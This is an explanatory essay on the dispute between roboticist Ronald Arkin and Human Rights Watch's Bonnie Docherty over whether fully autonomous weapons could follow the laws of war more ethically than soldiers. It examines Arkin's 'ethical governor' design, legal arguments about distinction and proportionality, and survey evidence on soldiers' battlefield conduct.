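# Bonnie Docherty's response to Ronald Arkin's claim that robots could fight more ethically

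## What did Arkin claim, and how would his "ethical governor" work?

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. Campaigners also call them "killer robots". Engineers, lawyers and governments have argued since the 2000s over whether anyone should build these weapons. One recurring claim is that a robot could eventually obey the laws of war better than a soldier.

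Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, is the best-known defender of the claim that robots could fight more ethically than humans. He directed the university's Mobile Robot Laboratory and wrote the 1998 textbook *Behavior-Based Robotics*. From 2006 the US Army Research Office paid him to work out how software might keep an armed robot within the law. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), described the goal as an artificial "conscience" for such a robot.

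Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (the Harvard clinic), has been among the most persistent critics of fully autonomous weapons. The two groups released their first joint report on the subject, *Losing Humanity*, on 19 November 2012. It urged governments to ban the weapons before anyone had built them, according to Harvard Law School's *IHRC report outlines concerns about killer robots*. The joint reports appeared under the institutions' names, though the acknowledgments of *Making the Case* (2016) name Docherty as lead writer. She has also argued the position under her own name. When the groups published *Mind the Gap*, on accountability, Common Dreams (2015) quoted her as saying that the lack of accountability "adds to the legal, moral, and technological case against fully ...".

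Both sides judge robots by international humanitarian law, the laws of war, and three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, so a pilot may bomb a column of tanks but not a line of refugees' cars. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, so a commander may not bring down an apartment block full of people to kill one sentry. Military necessity limits an army to force that is needed to defeat the enemy and that the law allows. An army may blow up a bridge that carries enemy supplies, but not one that no longer serves any military purpose.

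### A claim about soldiers as much as robots

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin wrote that he did not expect machines to be perfectly ethical in battle, but was convinced that they "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing". His claim would hold even if a robot sometimes broke the law, as long as soldiers in the same situation would have broken it more often.

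In his 2013 paper *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin limited his claim to narrow situations of "bounded morality", in which a machine need meet only the moral standards required by the task it was designed for. He envisioned robots working alongside soldiers in wars between states, not in the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time. He thought the goal was attainable, "but not soon and not easily".

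Arkin started from the poor record of human soldiers and gave six reasons for thinking that robots could do better. First, a robot need not protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching car holds a family or a bomb may fire out of fear for his life, but a commander can let a robot wait and risk losing it. Second, robots could carry sensors that people lack, such as wall-penetrating radar and acoustic and seismic detectors. Third, engineers can leave out the fear and anger that cloud soldiers' judgment. Fourth, a robot need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Fifth, computers can combine information from many sources before firing faster than a person can. Sixth, a robot in a team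 with soldiers could watch everyone's conduct and report violations, and its presence alone might discourage them.

Much of this list says what robots "need not" or "could" do. It describes robots that engineers might choose to build, but an army might choose differently. On the first reason, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) conceded in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that nothing guarantees a designer will make a robot value civilian lives above its own survival, though they held that an ethical robot must do so. The sixth reason does not require the robot to carry a weapon.

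"Better than soldiers" may also not be the right bar. In an online survey that Arkin's laboratory ran for the Army project, 66 percent of respondents wanted a robot to meet higher ethical standards than a soldier. The typical respondent was a young, educated American or Western European man who liked robots, so the survey is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, but its respondents were not generally hostile to the technology.

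### How the governor decides

The ethical governor is Arkin's proposal for building restraint into the robot. He took the name from the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them running within safe bounds. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a "bolt-on component" between the software that proposes the robot's next action and the hardware, including weapons, that carries it out. The proposed action, ρ, must never belong to the set of unethical lethal actions. If it does, the governor replaces it with a permissible action or with the null response, ∅, which means the robot holds its fire.

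The rules themselves take the form of constraints, of which there are two kinds. A prohibition forbids an attack, and its source is either the laws of war or the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may shoot. An obligation comes only from the rules of engagement and sets out what the robot must attack on this particular mission. Every constraint has a text for human readers and a logical formula for the machine. For the ban on attacking cultural property the formula is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". When both halves are true, the robot may not fire. (To "discriminate" a target, in this literature, is to identify it as a legitimate one.)

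Before the governor evaluates any shot, a human must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and the mission must involve some military necessity. The governor then runs four checks each time the robot's control software proposes an attack.

1. *Identification.* The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty. Below a set threshold it cannot fire, although it can manoeuvre for a better look.
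2. *Prohibitions.* A single prohibition that applies is enough to stop the attack. If it applies because the target has surrendered or lies wounded, the robot notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
3. *Obligations.* At least one obligation must apply. If none does, the robot carries on with its mission without firing.
4. *Proportionality.* The software looks for a way to hit the target without causing more damage than the target's importance justifies. If it finds none, the robot does not fire.

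The third check is stricter than the law, which permits many attacks without requiring them. Arkin and colleagues wanted it partly for accountability, because if the robot can fire only where a written order requires it, someone must have written that order and someone accepted it.

Only the last check involves much arithmetic. In the prototype, the software starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries the positions from which the robot could release it. It rejects any position that would break a prohibition, estimates casualties and damage to buildings for the rest, and keeps the least destructive. It then checks the result against a table in which Arkin's team graded targets from 1 to 5 for "military necessity": level 1 justified no collateral damage, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount and level 5 a high amount. If the damage is too great for the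 target's level, the software tries less effective weapons in turn until one is acceptable or none are left.

The team invented these values for the demonstration, and they are not a proposal for real missions. The label "military necessity" is more troubling, because in law military necessity limits the force an army may use, while the table uses the term for a score of the target's importance. The higher the score, the more civilian damage the robot may cause. This is closer to the "military advantage" side of the proportionality rule.

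### A cemetery and a convoy

Arkin's team tested the governor in MissionLab, the laboratory's own simulator for robot missions. In one test, a drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral, inside a zone where its orders allow it to attack. The team had set the control software to fire on every enemy it recognised, so it proposes an attack. The proposal passes the first check because the drone has identified the fighters. It fails the second because the team had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and the fighters are close to it, which meets both conditions in the formula on cultural property. The governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason to the human commander, without reaching the obligations or the proportionality calculation.

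The formula is stricter than the rule it encodes, which protects cultural property from attack. The formula also forbids attacking anything near that property, so it errs on the side of holding fire.

Arkin and colleagues based the test scene on a September 2006 Associated Press story headlined "Military Declined to Bomb Group of Taliban at Funeral". The soldiers in the real case had held their fire too, so the software matched their restraint but did not improve on it. The simulated drone also did not have to pick out fighters among mourners from the air, which was the hard part of the real situation.

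A second test reaches the fourth check. The drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out an attack as such, and the drone's orders oblige it to engage enemy convoys. The team had rated a Hellfire missile 20 percent effective against a small convoy and a 500-pound guided bomb 90 percent effective, so the software starts with the bomb. It rejects release points that would damage the hospital or the apartments and chooses one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The designers had decided beforehand, when they filled in the table, that this target justified limited collateral damage, so the attack goes ahead.

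### Guilt, responsibility and overrides

The governor is one of four ethical components in Arkin's architecture. Another, ethical behavioural control, would build the constraints into the software that proposes actions, so that fewer unlawful proposals would reach the governor. Arkin listed prototypes of the other three components in his report to the Army, but none of ethical behavioural control.

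Before a mission, the responsibility advisor requires the operator to log in, read and accept each obligation separately, review any prohibitions that have changed since training, and type a name to take responsibility. The advisor also handles overrides. A single operator can immediately stop the robot from firing. Making it fire against the governor's decision requires coded authorisation from two people, and the system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues were uneasy about this second kind of override because it would let operators break the laws of war, and they suggested that it might be wise to leave it out.

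The third component, the ethical adaptor, comes into play after an attack has gone wrong. It keeps a running score that Arkin calls guilt. Arkin, in *Moral Emotions for Robots*, chose guilt because psychologists credit it with producing constructive change in behaviour, and adapted a mathematical model of it by the psychologists Smits and De Boeck. The robot feels nothing; the score is a number that restricts what it may do. After each attack the adaptor compares the damage observed with the damage forecast. If the outcome is worse than the forecast by more than a set margin, it adds

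Guilt = a × (β − θ)

where β is a weighted sum of the harm done, θ is a threshold fixed for each robot, and a is a scaling factor that shrinks as the mission becomes more important.

In a worked example by Arkin and colleagues, a robotic helicopter drops a guided bomb after forecasting no civilian harm. Two civilians die and the blast badly damages a building. Each death adds 1 point, the unforeseen casualties add another 50 and the unforeseen damage to the building adds 25. With θ left out and a scaling factor of 0.75 for a mission of middling importance, the score is 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75 out of a maximum of 100, which is enough to disable the guided bombs. The helicopter uses a Hellfire missile in its next attack and kills more civilians than forecast. The score, which never falls during a mission, reaches the maximum. All the helicopter's weapons then lock until a human review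 or an operator's override, though it can still fly reconnaissance.

Of the 77 points before scaling, 75 come from the gap between forecast and outcome. The weights are placeholders, but the design itself also emphasizes this gap. When an attack does no more harm than the governor had forecast and accepted, the robot's self-assessment adds nothing to the score, even if civilians died. Only criticism from a human could then raise the score. The score may be useful, but calling it "guilt" is an overstatement because it mostly measures bad forecasting.

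### The summary in "Losing Humanity"

*Losing Humanity*, by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, summarizes the governor in two steps. The robot first determines whether an attack would violate a constraint and whether its orders require the attack, both yes-or-no questions. An algorithm then tests proportionality. The outline is fair, and it includes the condition that orders must require the attack, which a hurried reader of Arkin could easily miss.

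The most important omission from the two steps is the certainty threshold. The robot estimates from sensor data whether someone is a combatant, and a human has to decide in advance how certain that estimate must be to count as a "yes". Including this would have helped the two bodies' own case, because it shows how much of the legal judgment happens before the governor applies any rule. The two steps also leave out the adaptor and the responsibility advisor. Omitting the advisor is worse for Arkin, because the report stresses how difficult it is to hold anyone accountable, and the advisor is his answer to that difficulty.

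### What Arkin had not solved

Arkin was open about how little he had built. In the conclusion of his first long technical report on the architecture, which Schneier reprinted in a January 2008 blog post, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary" and said it was too early to tell whether the venture would succeed. Five years later, with a prototype tested only in simulation, he still spoke of "baby-steps" and denied having anything ready for the field.

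Meanwhile, Arkin's list of "daunting problems" had grown. The first version had four: turning treaties into rules that a machine can use, keeping its behaviour within ethical bounds, adjusting the rules after a violation, and assigning responsibility. In 2010 he added a fifth, perception good enough to tell combatants from non-combatants. The governor depends most on this one. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that their research assumes accurate identification of targets, which was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", though they expected better sensors and faster computers to surpass human performance eventually. In 2013 Arkin named the problem again, along with recognising people who are hors de combat (out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness). The governor has instructions for how to treat such people, but it relies on the robot's sensors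 to identify them.

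## Could a robot with an ethical governor obey the laws of war?

Arkin hoped that better sensors would one day let his governor work in the field. Docherty, named as researcher and writer in the acknowledgments of Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), argued that better sensors would not be enough. The laws of war often require a soldier to judge what other people intend, or how many civilian deaths a military gain can justify. She said a machine could not make such judgments and gave an example for each of the three main rules.

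### Children with toy guns

Distinguishing soldiers from civilians is easier when both sides wear uniforms. The countries likely to field fully autonomous weapons first had mostly been fighting insurgents who dress as civilians. The laws of war allow soldiers to attack a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting, so soldiers often have to judge by what a person is doing.

In Docherty's example, adapted from one by the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, two children play with toy guns near a soldier. Their frightened mother runs after them, yelling at them to stop. A human soldier could recognise that she is afraid and the children are playing, but a robot might register two armed people and a third running towards it, and open fire.

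A governor would not necessarily help, because it relies on labels from other software. Suppose the recognition software labels the children as combatants, with a certainty above the threshold. No prohibition applies, and if the robot's orders oblige it to engage armed fighters, the attack passes the first three checks. The proportionality check is also wrong, because the software counts the children as targets and not as expected civilian harm. The governor could therefore permit an attack that kills the children even if all its rules were correct.

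Arkin's partial answer is that a robot can wait, because it doesn't need to fire to save itself. It could let the mother come closer while it gathers more information. But the certainty threshold protects her only if the software estimates its own certainty accurately, and software can assign high certainty to a wrong answer. The robot also can't wait every time. A robot that never fired would kill no civilians, but no army would want it, and Arkin's goal was for robots to obey the law better than soldiers do "without mission performance erosion".

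Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two military lawyers at the US Naval War College, thought Docherty overrated human sight. They pointed out in *Out of the Loop* that pilots already attack aircraft from beyond visual range, where nobody can read a face. In 1994 American F-15 pilots made a close visual pass over two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. When the USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner, the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Human judgment failed in both cases, but instruments measure much of what matters in identifying an aircraft, whereas no instrument measures whether a child is playing.

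### An enemy leader in a busy city

Courts and armed forces usually judge proportionality by asking whether a "reasonable military commander", with the information available at the time, would have expected the attack to cause excessive civilian harm.

Docherty imagined an autonomous aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a populated area. Cars come and go, and a school bus might drive into the scene. The aircraft must keep updating its estimate of civilian deaths and weigh those deaths against the value of killing this leader at this point in the war. She thought the changing scene might overwhelm the machine, and that the weighing "cannot be boiled down to a simple algorithm".

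Estimating the harm to civilians looks easier than judging the military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher described a procedure that attacking forces already use to estimate harm, based on a weapon's precision and blast, the materials of nearby buildings and the chance that civilians are inside. They saw no reason why a computer could not run it. They were more cautious about military advantage, which they called "always contextual". An attack that destroys a command post and kills five civilians brings a greater advantage early in a war than after the enemy's forces have fallen into disarray.

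Arkin's prototype relies on a table that people fill in before the mission. An enemy leader might get the top score, which permits a high level of collateral damage. If he lost his command yesterday, or is driving to ceasefire talks, the governor will still apply the outdated score. Docherty's example is a serious problem for the governor as built. It is weaker as proof that no machine could ever do the weighing, because she based that claim on the opinions of experts, who had not tested it.

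### The intruder on the ground

To illustrate the problem of military necessity, Docherty gave the example of a robot sentry that has just shot an intruder. The blast may merely have knocked him over. He may be faking an injury, or lightly wounded and easy to capture, or too badly hurt to threaten anyone. If he is hors de combat (out of the fight), a second shot is unlawful. She thought a robot would have trouble telling these possibilities apart and might shoot him again needlessly.

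Sentries of roughly this kind already existed. In 2010 South Korea installed the SGR-1 for testing along the Demilitarized Zone, which separates it from North Korea. Its sensors could detect a person two miles away by day, but detection at that distance is little help in judging how badly the person is hurt. A human had to give the command to fire.

The law helps a programmer more here than Docherty allowed. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a wounded man is protected if his wounds leave him unable to defend himself, provided that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Sensors can detect some of that conduct. An army could program the sentry to hold its fire after the first hit unless the man reaches for a weapon, and to call soldiers to collect him. This would spare some people whom the law allows the army to shoot, but it would also give some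 attackers a second chance. It would still require some judgment, because a man pressing a hand to a wound under his jacket can look very much like a man reaching for a pistol.

### From "incapable" to "highly unlikely"

Docherty supported her case with two phrases from Arkin's own 2009 book. *Losing Humanity* notes that even strong proponents admit that compliance with the law raises "outstanding issues", and that telling soldiers from civilians is one of several "daunting problems". The quotation is fair, but Arkin was listing work still to do, and these problems may yet be solved.

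Later uses of these phrases are less careful. Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) and *Making the Case* (2016) both join them to a third, "theoretically achievable", and attribute all three to "critics" who are content to believe in a solution. The third phrase comes from Schmitt's discussion of whether a machine could compute its doubt about a target. The footnotes make this clear, but the main text reads as though the same people had admitted the problems and then dismissed them.

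Meanwhile, the reports' own claim became more cautious. *Losing Humanity* states in its summary that fully autonomous robots "would be incapable" of meeting the law's standards, but in a later chapter that they "would appear to be incapable". In 2014 the two organisations thought it likely that the weapons would "never be capable of reliably complying". In 2016, with Docherty as lead writer, they wrote that the weapons "would likely be unable to comply reliably". They acknowledged that future technology was uncertain, but thought it "highly unlikely" that technology could ever reproduce all the human qualities the rules require. In both later papers, however, they still insisted that machines "simply cannot" understand unforeseen behaviour as people do.

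*Beyond the Ban*, an article comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers, uses the label "techno-pessimists" for scholars who think the weapons will never be able to comply with the laws of war. The label fits *Losing Humanity*. It fits *Making the Case* less well, mainly because that report adds the word "reliably" to the claim. Reliability comes in degrees, and soldiers are not perfectly reliable either. Schmitt and Thurnher argued that the law may not hold an autonomous weapon to a higher standard than one that a human operates. If the dispute is about reliability, error rates should settle much of it, and Arkin had wanted to argue on those terms from the start.

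### Arkin's narrower missions

In 2013, Arkin replied to *Losing Humanity* that saying such robots cannot be built "does not make it true", and cited supersonic aircraft and space stations as things people did build. He saw "no fundamental scientific barriers" to robots that behave better than humans in war. This is a modest claim, because engineers can fail for a very long time at a task that breaks no law of nature.

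Arkin's stronger reply was bounded morality, which doesn't require engineers to build a machine with a person's full moral abilities. Arkin (2015) listed suitable missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in the Demilitarized Zone. He still wanted to limit the robots to wars between states, because civilians are more likely to be nearby in a counterinsurgency.

This limit resolves the toy-gun example, at least if armies respect it, because that scene belongs to a counterinsurgency. The sentry example remains a problem because sentry duty is on Arkin's list of jobs for robots. Room clearing is a stranger choice for that list, because the mission is narrow but the judgment it requires is about as hard as any in war. The room may contain a gunman, a family, or a gunman holding a family hostage, and whoever enters has perhaps a second to decide. Wars between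 states also reach cities, so the example of the leader and the school bus remains a problem too.

### Who makes the judgment, and when?

Schmitt and Thurnher had a different way out. They denied that the machine would be making the legal judgment at all. In a passage that *Making the Case* quotes, they wrote that "human operators, not machines or software" would make the subjective decisions, though sometimes earlier than has been usual. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, added that the weapons, as then envisaged, would attack only targets that met preset criteria, inside an area that human operators had chosen. (He and Docherty were old opponents. She had co-written a reply to him about the conduct of the Iraq war in 2003.)

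On this view, the commander decides before launch that killing the leader justifies a certain risk to civilians, and the aircraft carries out the decision. *Making the Case* answers that deciding to deploy a weapon is different from deciding to attack with it. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on conditions at the time of the attack. A commander who decides earlier must rely on what programmers and manufacturers predict the weapon will do, and they cannot foresee every situation it will face.

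Both sides have part of the law right. As Schmitt and Thurnher explained, the lawfulness of an attack depends on what the attacker reasonably expected. If a commander reasonably expects five civilian deaths and the strike unpredictably causes fifteen, the attack is lawful so long as five would not have been excessive. A pilot who fires a missile also gives up some control before it lands. But the law also requires attackers to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. Someone watching the street can do that when the school bus appears, but if the weapon is out of contact, only the weapon itself can stop the attack.

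The time between release and attack therefore matters a great deal. A commander who releases a weapon to strike a known building within minutes can reasonably claim to have judged that attack, but one who releases it at dawn to search a city until dusk has approved a kind of attack without judging any particular one. Schmitt and Thurnher partly accepted this. They held that if a weapon cannot recognise civilians, its users must at least be able to confine it to a place and, arguably, to a period of time. They also cited a Pentagon directive requiring an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks in the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions.

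### From the desert to the town

With limits like these, defenders of the weapons can describe uses that look plainly lawful. Schmitt and Thurnher suggested using them against tanks in a remote desert, or from warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. Even a weapon that cannot recognise civilians could be lawful in such places, because no civilians would be there.

*Making the Case* replies with the history of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Before a treaty banned them in 2008, their defenders often argued that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert. But armies used them widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Docherty and her co-writers concluded that once armies have stockpiled a weapon, they rarely limit it to the cases its defenders had in mind.

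Schmitt and Thurnher unintentionally supplied a similar example. They used Iraq's Scud missiles to show that an inaccurate weapon can still be lawful, since an army could fire it at troops in open desert. They also noted that Iraq repeatedly fired Scuds at cities in the 1990–91 war.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because software could disable an autonomous weapon outside a set area, whereas nothing in a cluster bomb stops it from working over a town. How much protection this gives depends on who controls the software. An army that wants to use the weapon in a town can redraw the boundary, and *Making the Case* warns that repressive governments and armed groups could override the programming. The Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends American warships against missiles, is a milder example of a weapon moving beyond its original setting. In 2005 the United States deployed a land version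 at bases in Iraq. The gun still shot down incoming munitions, but on land the falling shrapnel can hit people living nearby. The desert argument depends on a weapon's surroundings, which in this case changed even though the gun's task did not.

### Must a machine be "programmed in advance"?

Much of the argument about judgment depends on the premise that machines "must be programmed in advance". Both the 2014 and the 2016 papers state this, and infer that machines cannot cope with situations their programmers did not foresee. The premise describes Arkin's governor well, since people write each of its constraints as a formula, but it describes the AI of 2025 and 2026 poorly. Developers now train models on enormous numbers of examples, and these models respond to scenes and questions for which nobody wrote a rule. Given a clear photograph of the mother and children, a current general-purpose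 model can suggest that the guns are toys and the woman is alarmed. It can also state the proportionality rule and argue for or against the strike on the leader.

Docherty also quoted Guarini and Bello's argument that a system without emotions could not predict other people's emotions from its own states. That may be true, but current models infer fear or playfulness from patterns in their training data instead. Noel Sharkey, the computer scientist who reviewed *Losing Humanity* before publication, expected machines with human-like intelligence to remain science fiction for at least a hundred years, an estimate that looks far too long fourteen years later.

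*Making the Case* raises a different worry in its discussion of human control, and this one still stands. If a weapon learns, or adapts what it knows to new surroundings, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do. Recent AI has weakened the objection that machines are too rigid but strengthened the objection that they are unpredictable. This complicates the arguments of Docherty's opponents. Schmitt and Thurnher's argument requires a commander who can foresee how the weapon will behave. Arkin's requires a trustworthy certainty score, but a trained model can give a wrong answer a high score when a scene is unlike those it learned from.

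A machine's ability to interpret a photograph correctly does not show that a weapon would choose correctly through smoke, at several hundred metres, against people trying to fool it. A fair test would show soldiers and machines the same sensor footage under the same time pressure and count how many civilians each would have shot and how many fighters each would have missed. Proportionality would be harder to test because experienced commanders disagree about the right answer.

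No public record from the battlefield provides such a comparison. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, reported that armies had used weapons with a fully autonomous mode in Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, but noted that it was unclear whether Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher drones had ever attacked in that mode, since a human normally supervises them. If outsiders cannot tell which attacks were autonomous, they cannot work out how often the machines chose the wrong target. Heller, a professor of international law, still thought it "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons obey the law better than soldiers. He based that forecast on the well-documented failings of human judgment and the rapid improvement of sensors and AI. Those are good reasons to run the test, but they do not show what its results would be.

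## Would a robot without emotions spare more civilians, or fewer?

Docherty and Arkin agree that emotions can make soldiers dangerous. A frightened soldier may shoot too early, and one who has just lost a friend may want revenge. In *Making the Case*, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic grant that Arkin's point about fear, anger, pain and hunger has "some merit". Their 2018 report, *Heed the Call*, also acknowledges "some advantages" in a weapon that feels neither anger nor fear.

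But a robot without emotions would lack pity as well as rage. In a 2016 article under her own name in The Conversation, Docherty argued that people have empathy and so "can feel the emotional weight of harming another individual". Their respect for human dignity, she wrote, "can – and should – serve as a check on killing". Robots have no compassion, so an army that let them make its decisions would lose that check.

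*Heed the Call* contains a longer version of the argument. To treat people humanely, a soldier needs compassion as the motive and judgment as the means. Compassion depends on empathy, the ability to understand and share what someone else feels, which people have partly because they have been hurt themselves. A compassionate soldier would rather capture an enemy than wound him, and rather wound him than kill him. A robot has never been hurt, so Human Rights Watch and the clinic conclude that it could not feel compassion.

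They are probably right that no weapon an army could build today would spare people out of feeling. But preferring capture to killing is a behaviour, and it protects a man who surrenders whether or not the weapon aimed at him feels anything. What matters for civilians is whether a machine could show the same restraint for some other reason.

### A child with a rifle

Suppose a twelve-year-old boy fighting for an armed group walks towards a checkpoint with a rifle. The laws of war allow a soldier to shoot him because he is taking a direct part in the fighting. But many soldiers would look for another way. They might shout, fire a warning shot, or fall back and hope he puts the rifle down.

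This example is awkward for Arkin because he measures success by obedience to the law. A robot that obeyed the law perfectly could outperform human soldiers on this measure even if it killed every armed child it was legally allowed to kill, including some whom the soldiers would have spared.

However, the soldier at the checkpoint feels fear as well as pity, because the boy has a rifle. Arkin argued that a robot could replace "shoot first, ask questions later" with "first do no harm", since a commander can accept losing it. He added that soldiers learn to take risks for the sake of civilians but that some find this hard. A robot that waits might therefore spare a boy whom a kind but terrified soldier would shoot. Whether robots or soldiers would spare more children depends on how often pity overcomes fear in real soldiers, and both sides have cited evidence about that.

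### What American troops in Iraq admitted

Arkin's evidence includes the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. The survey was anonymous, and it was the first in its series to ask about battlefield ethics. Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, published the shares who agreed with six statements:

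| Statement | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| All non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture is acceptable to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Torture is acceptable to gather information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| I would risk my own safety to help a non-combatant in danger | 25% | 24% |
| I would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |

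In the same survey, about 10 percent of troops admitted mistreating non-combatants, either by damaging Iraqi property or by hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary, according to the Army's news release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) later reported that 37 percent of the soldiers had insulted or cursed at non-combatants, 13 percent had damaged property needlessly and 6 percent had hit or kicked someone needlessly. The published figures do not quite match. Warner and colleagues also put the share of soldiers who would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person at 44 percent, not 55, though on either figure about half did not say they would.

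Arkin cited the survey when he wrote that strict obedience to the laws of war seems "unreasonable and unattainable by a significant number of soldiers". The survey makes it hard to treat compassion as a dependable safeguard. Only a quarter of the troops said they would risk their safety for a civilian, and a robot could take that risk every time. The answers about reporting comrades also support his proposal for a robot that reports violations.

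The survey is weaker evidence about killing, because the acts that soldiers admitted were insults, property damage and blows. A robot would not kick anyone out of frustration, but that does not tell us how often it would shoot the wrong person. The survey also could not count the times a soldier could lawfully have shot someone and chose not to. That kind of mercy usually leaves no record, whereas cruelty leaves victims and sometimes leads to an investigation, so any tally of misconduct will make human emotions look worse than they are.

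In a result that bears directly on Arkin's claim about anger, Harben reported that soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels. The same was true of soldiers who had seen heavy combat and of those who screened positive for a mental-health problem. These groups presumably overlap, so it is hard to tell how much of the mistreatment anger caused. When Warner and colleagues studied a single brigade in more detail, they found that the frequency and intensity of combat best predicted unethical behaviour, and that post-traumatic stress disorder had no significant effect once they accounted for combat.

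Arkin's own list of likely causes of war crimes also goes beyond emotion. It includes revenge, frustration and pleasure in killing, which a robot would not feel, but also unclear orders, weak leadership and pressure from above for a high body count. The last three would remain if robots did the fighting. A commander under that pressure could lower the robots' certainty threshold.

Soldiers' conduct can also change. Warner and colleagues found that a short course seemed to help a good deal, although Arkin wrote that war crimes persist despite advances in training. Officers in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers led discussions of 60 to 90 minutes built around clips from war films, including a scene from *Black Hawk Down* in which soldiers must decide whether a child is a fighter. The share of surveyed soldiers who reported needlessly damaging or destroying property fell from 13.6 percent before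 the course to 5.0 percent three months after it. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent.

The study compared two random samples from the same brigade and had no untrained control group, so other changes during the deployment may explain some of the improvement. Some soldiers may just have learned which answers their officers wanted. Still, if ninety minutes of discussion can achieve even half of the improvement, a fair test of a future robot should compare it with well-trained soldiers, not the troops of 2006.

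### How many soldiers fired?

*Making the Case* and *Heed the Call* both quote Dave Grossman, a retired US Army Ranger who wrote *On Killing* (1995), to show that people resist killing. Grossman described "an intense resistance" to killing, so strong that many soldiers die before they can overcome it. Part of his evidence came from S.L.A. Marshall, an Army historian who interviewed American soldiers during the Second World War. Marshall claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that usually only 15 to 20 percent of troops would fire at the enemy. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic repeat the figure in a footnote and add that those who held their fire were not cowards, since many risked their lives to rescue comrades or fetch ammunition.

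The figure is weak evidence. The historian Roger Spiller examined Marshall's work in 1988 and concluded that the systematic data behind it had probably never existed. Marshall's surviving notes contained no such statistics, and an officer who had gone with him to many of the interviews could not remember him asking who had fired. Another historian, Robert Engen, later studied wartime questionnaires from Canadian infantry officers and found little sign that their men failed to shoot.

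Human Rights Watch and the clinic also cite accounts of American Civil War soldiers who loaded their rifles repeatedly without firing, and of nineteenth-century French troops who shot into the air. This behaviour might show reluctance to kill, but it might also show panic, since a terrified soldier can reload without noticing that his rifle hasn't fired.

Even if Grossman was right, his book does little to support Docherty's side. He argued that after 1945 the US Army overcame recruits' resistance to killing by drilling them to fire by reflex at man-shaped targets, and that the share who fired rose to about 55 percent in Korea and at least 90 percent in Vietnam. If so, modern armies have already trained away much of the restraint that the two organisations fear losing to robots. Arkin quotes the same book for the opposite purpose, in a passage about atrocity and what "resides within man and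 permits him to perform these acts".

This research also doesn't fully support the conclusion that Human Rights Watch and the clinic need. As they acknowledge, the studies mostly concern soldiers' reluctance to kill enemy fighters. They think it "reasonable to assume" that soldiers are even more reluctant to kill civilians, or enemies who have surrendered or been wounded. That is plausible when a soldier can see his target and believes the person is harmless, but much less so for the 17 percent of troops in Iraq who thought they should treat every non-combatant as an insurgent. Many of the civilians who die in wars are also killed by bombs and shells, whose crews usually never see them. Compassion is unlikely to restrain an artilleryman ten miles away, so replacing him with a machine would lose less of it than replacing a soldier at a checkpoint.

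### Could engineers program mercy?

Arkin tried to give robots something like a moral emotion. His ethical adaptor keeps a guilt score and locks weapons after attacks that do more harm than forecast. This does not answer Docherty's objection. If the robot identifies the boy at the checkpoint as a fighter and kills him with no other damage, the attack has gone as forecast and the score does not change. The adaptor also adds guilt only after someone has died, whereas a soldier may hold his fire because he can imagine how he will feel afterwards.

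The ethical governor is a better answer, because it also enforces an army's rules of engagement, which can be stricter than the law. Engineers could prohibit the robot from firing at anyone who may be a child, just as Arkin's team prohibited attacks near a cemetery. The robot would then hold its fire without needing compassion, even when the law allowed the shot.

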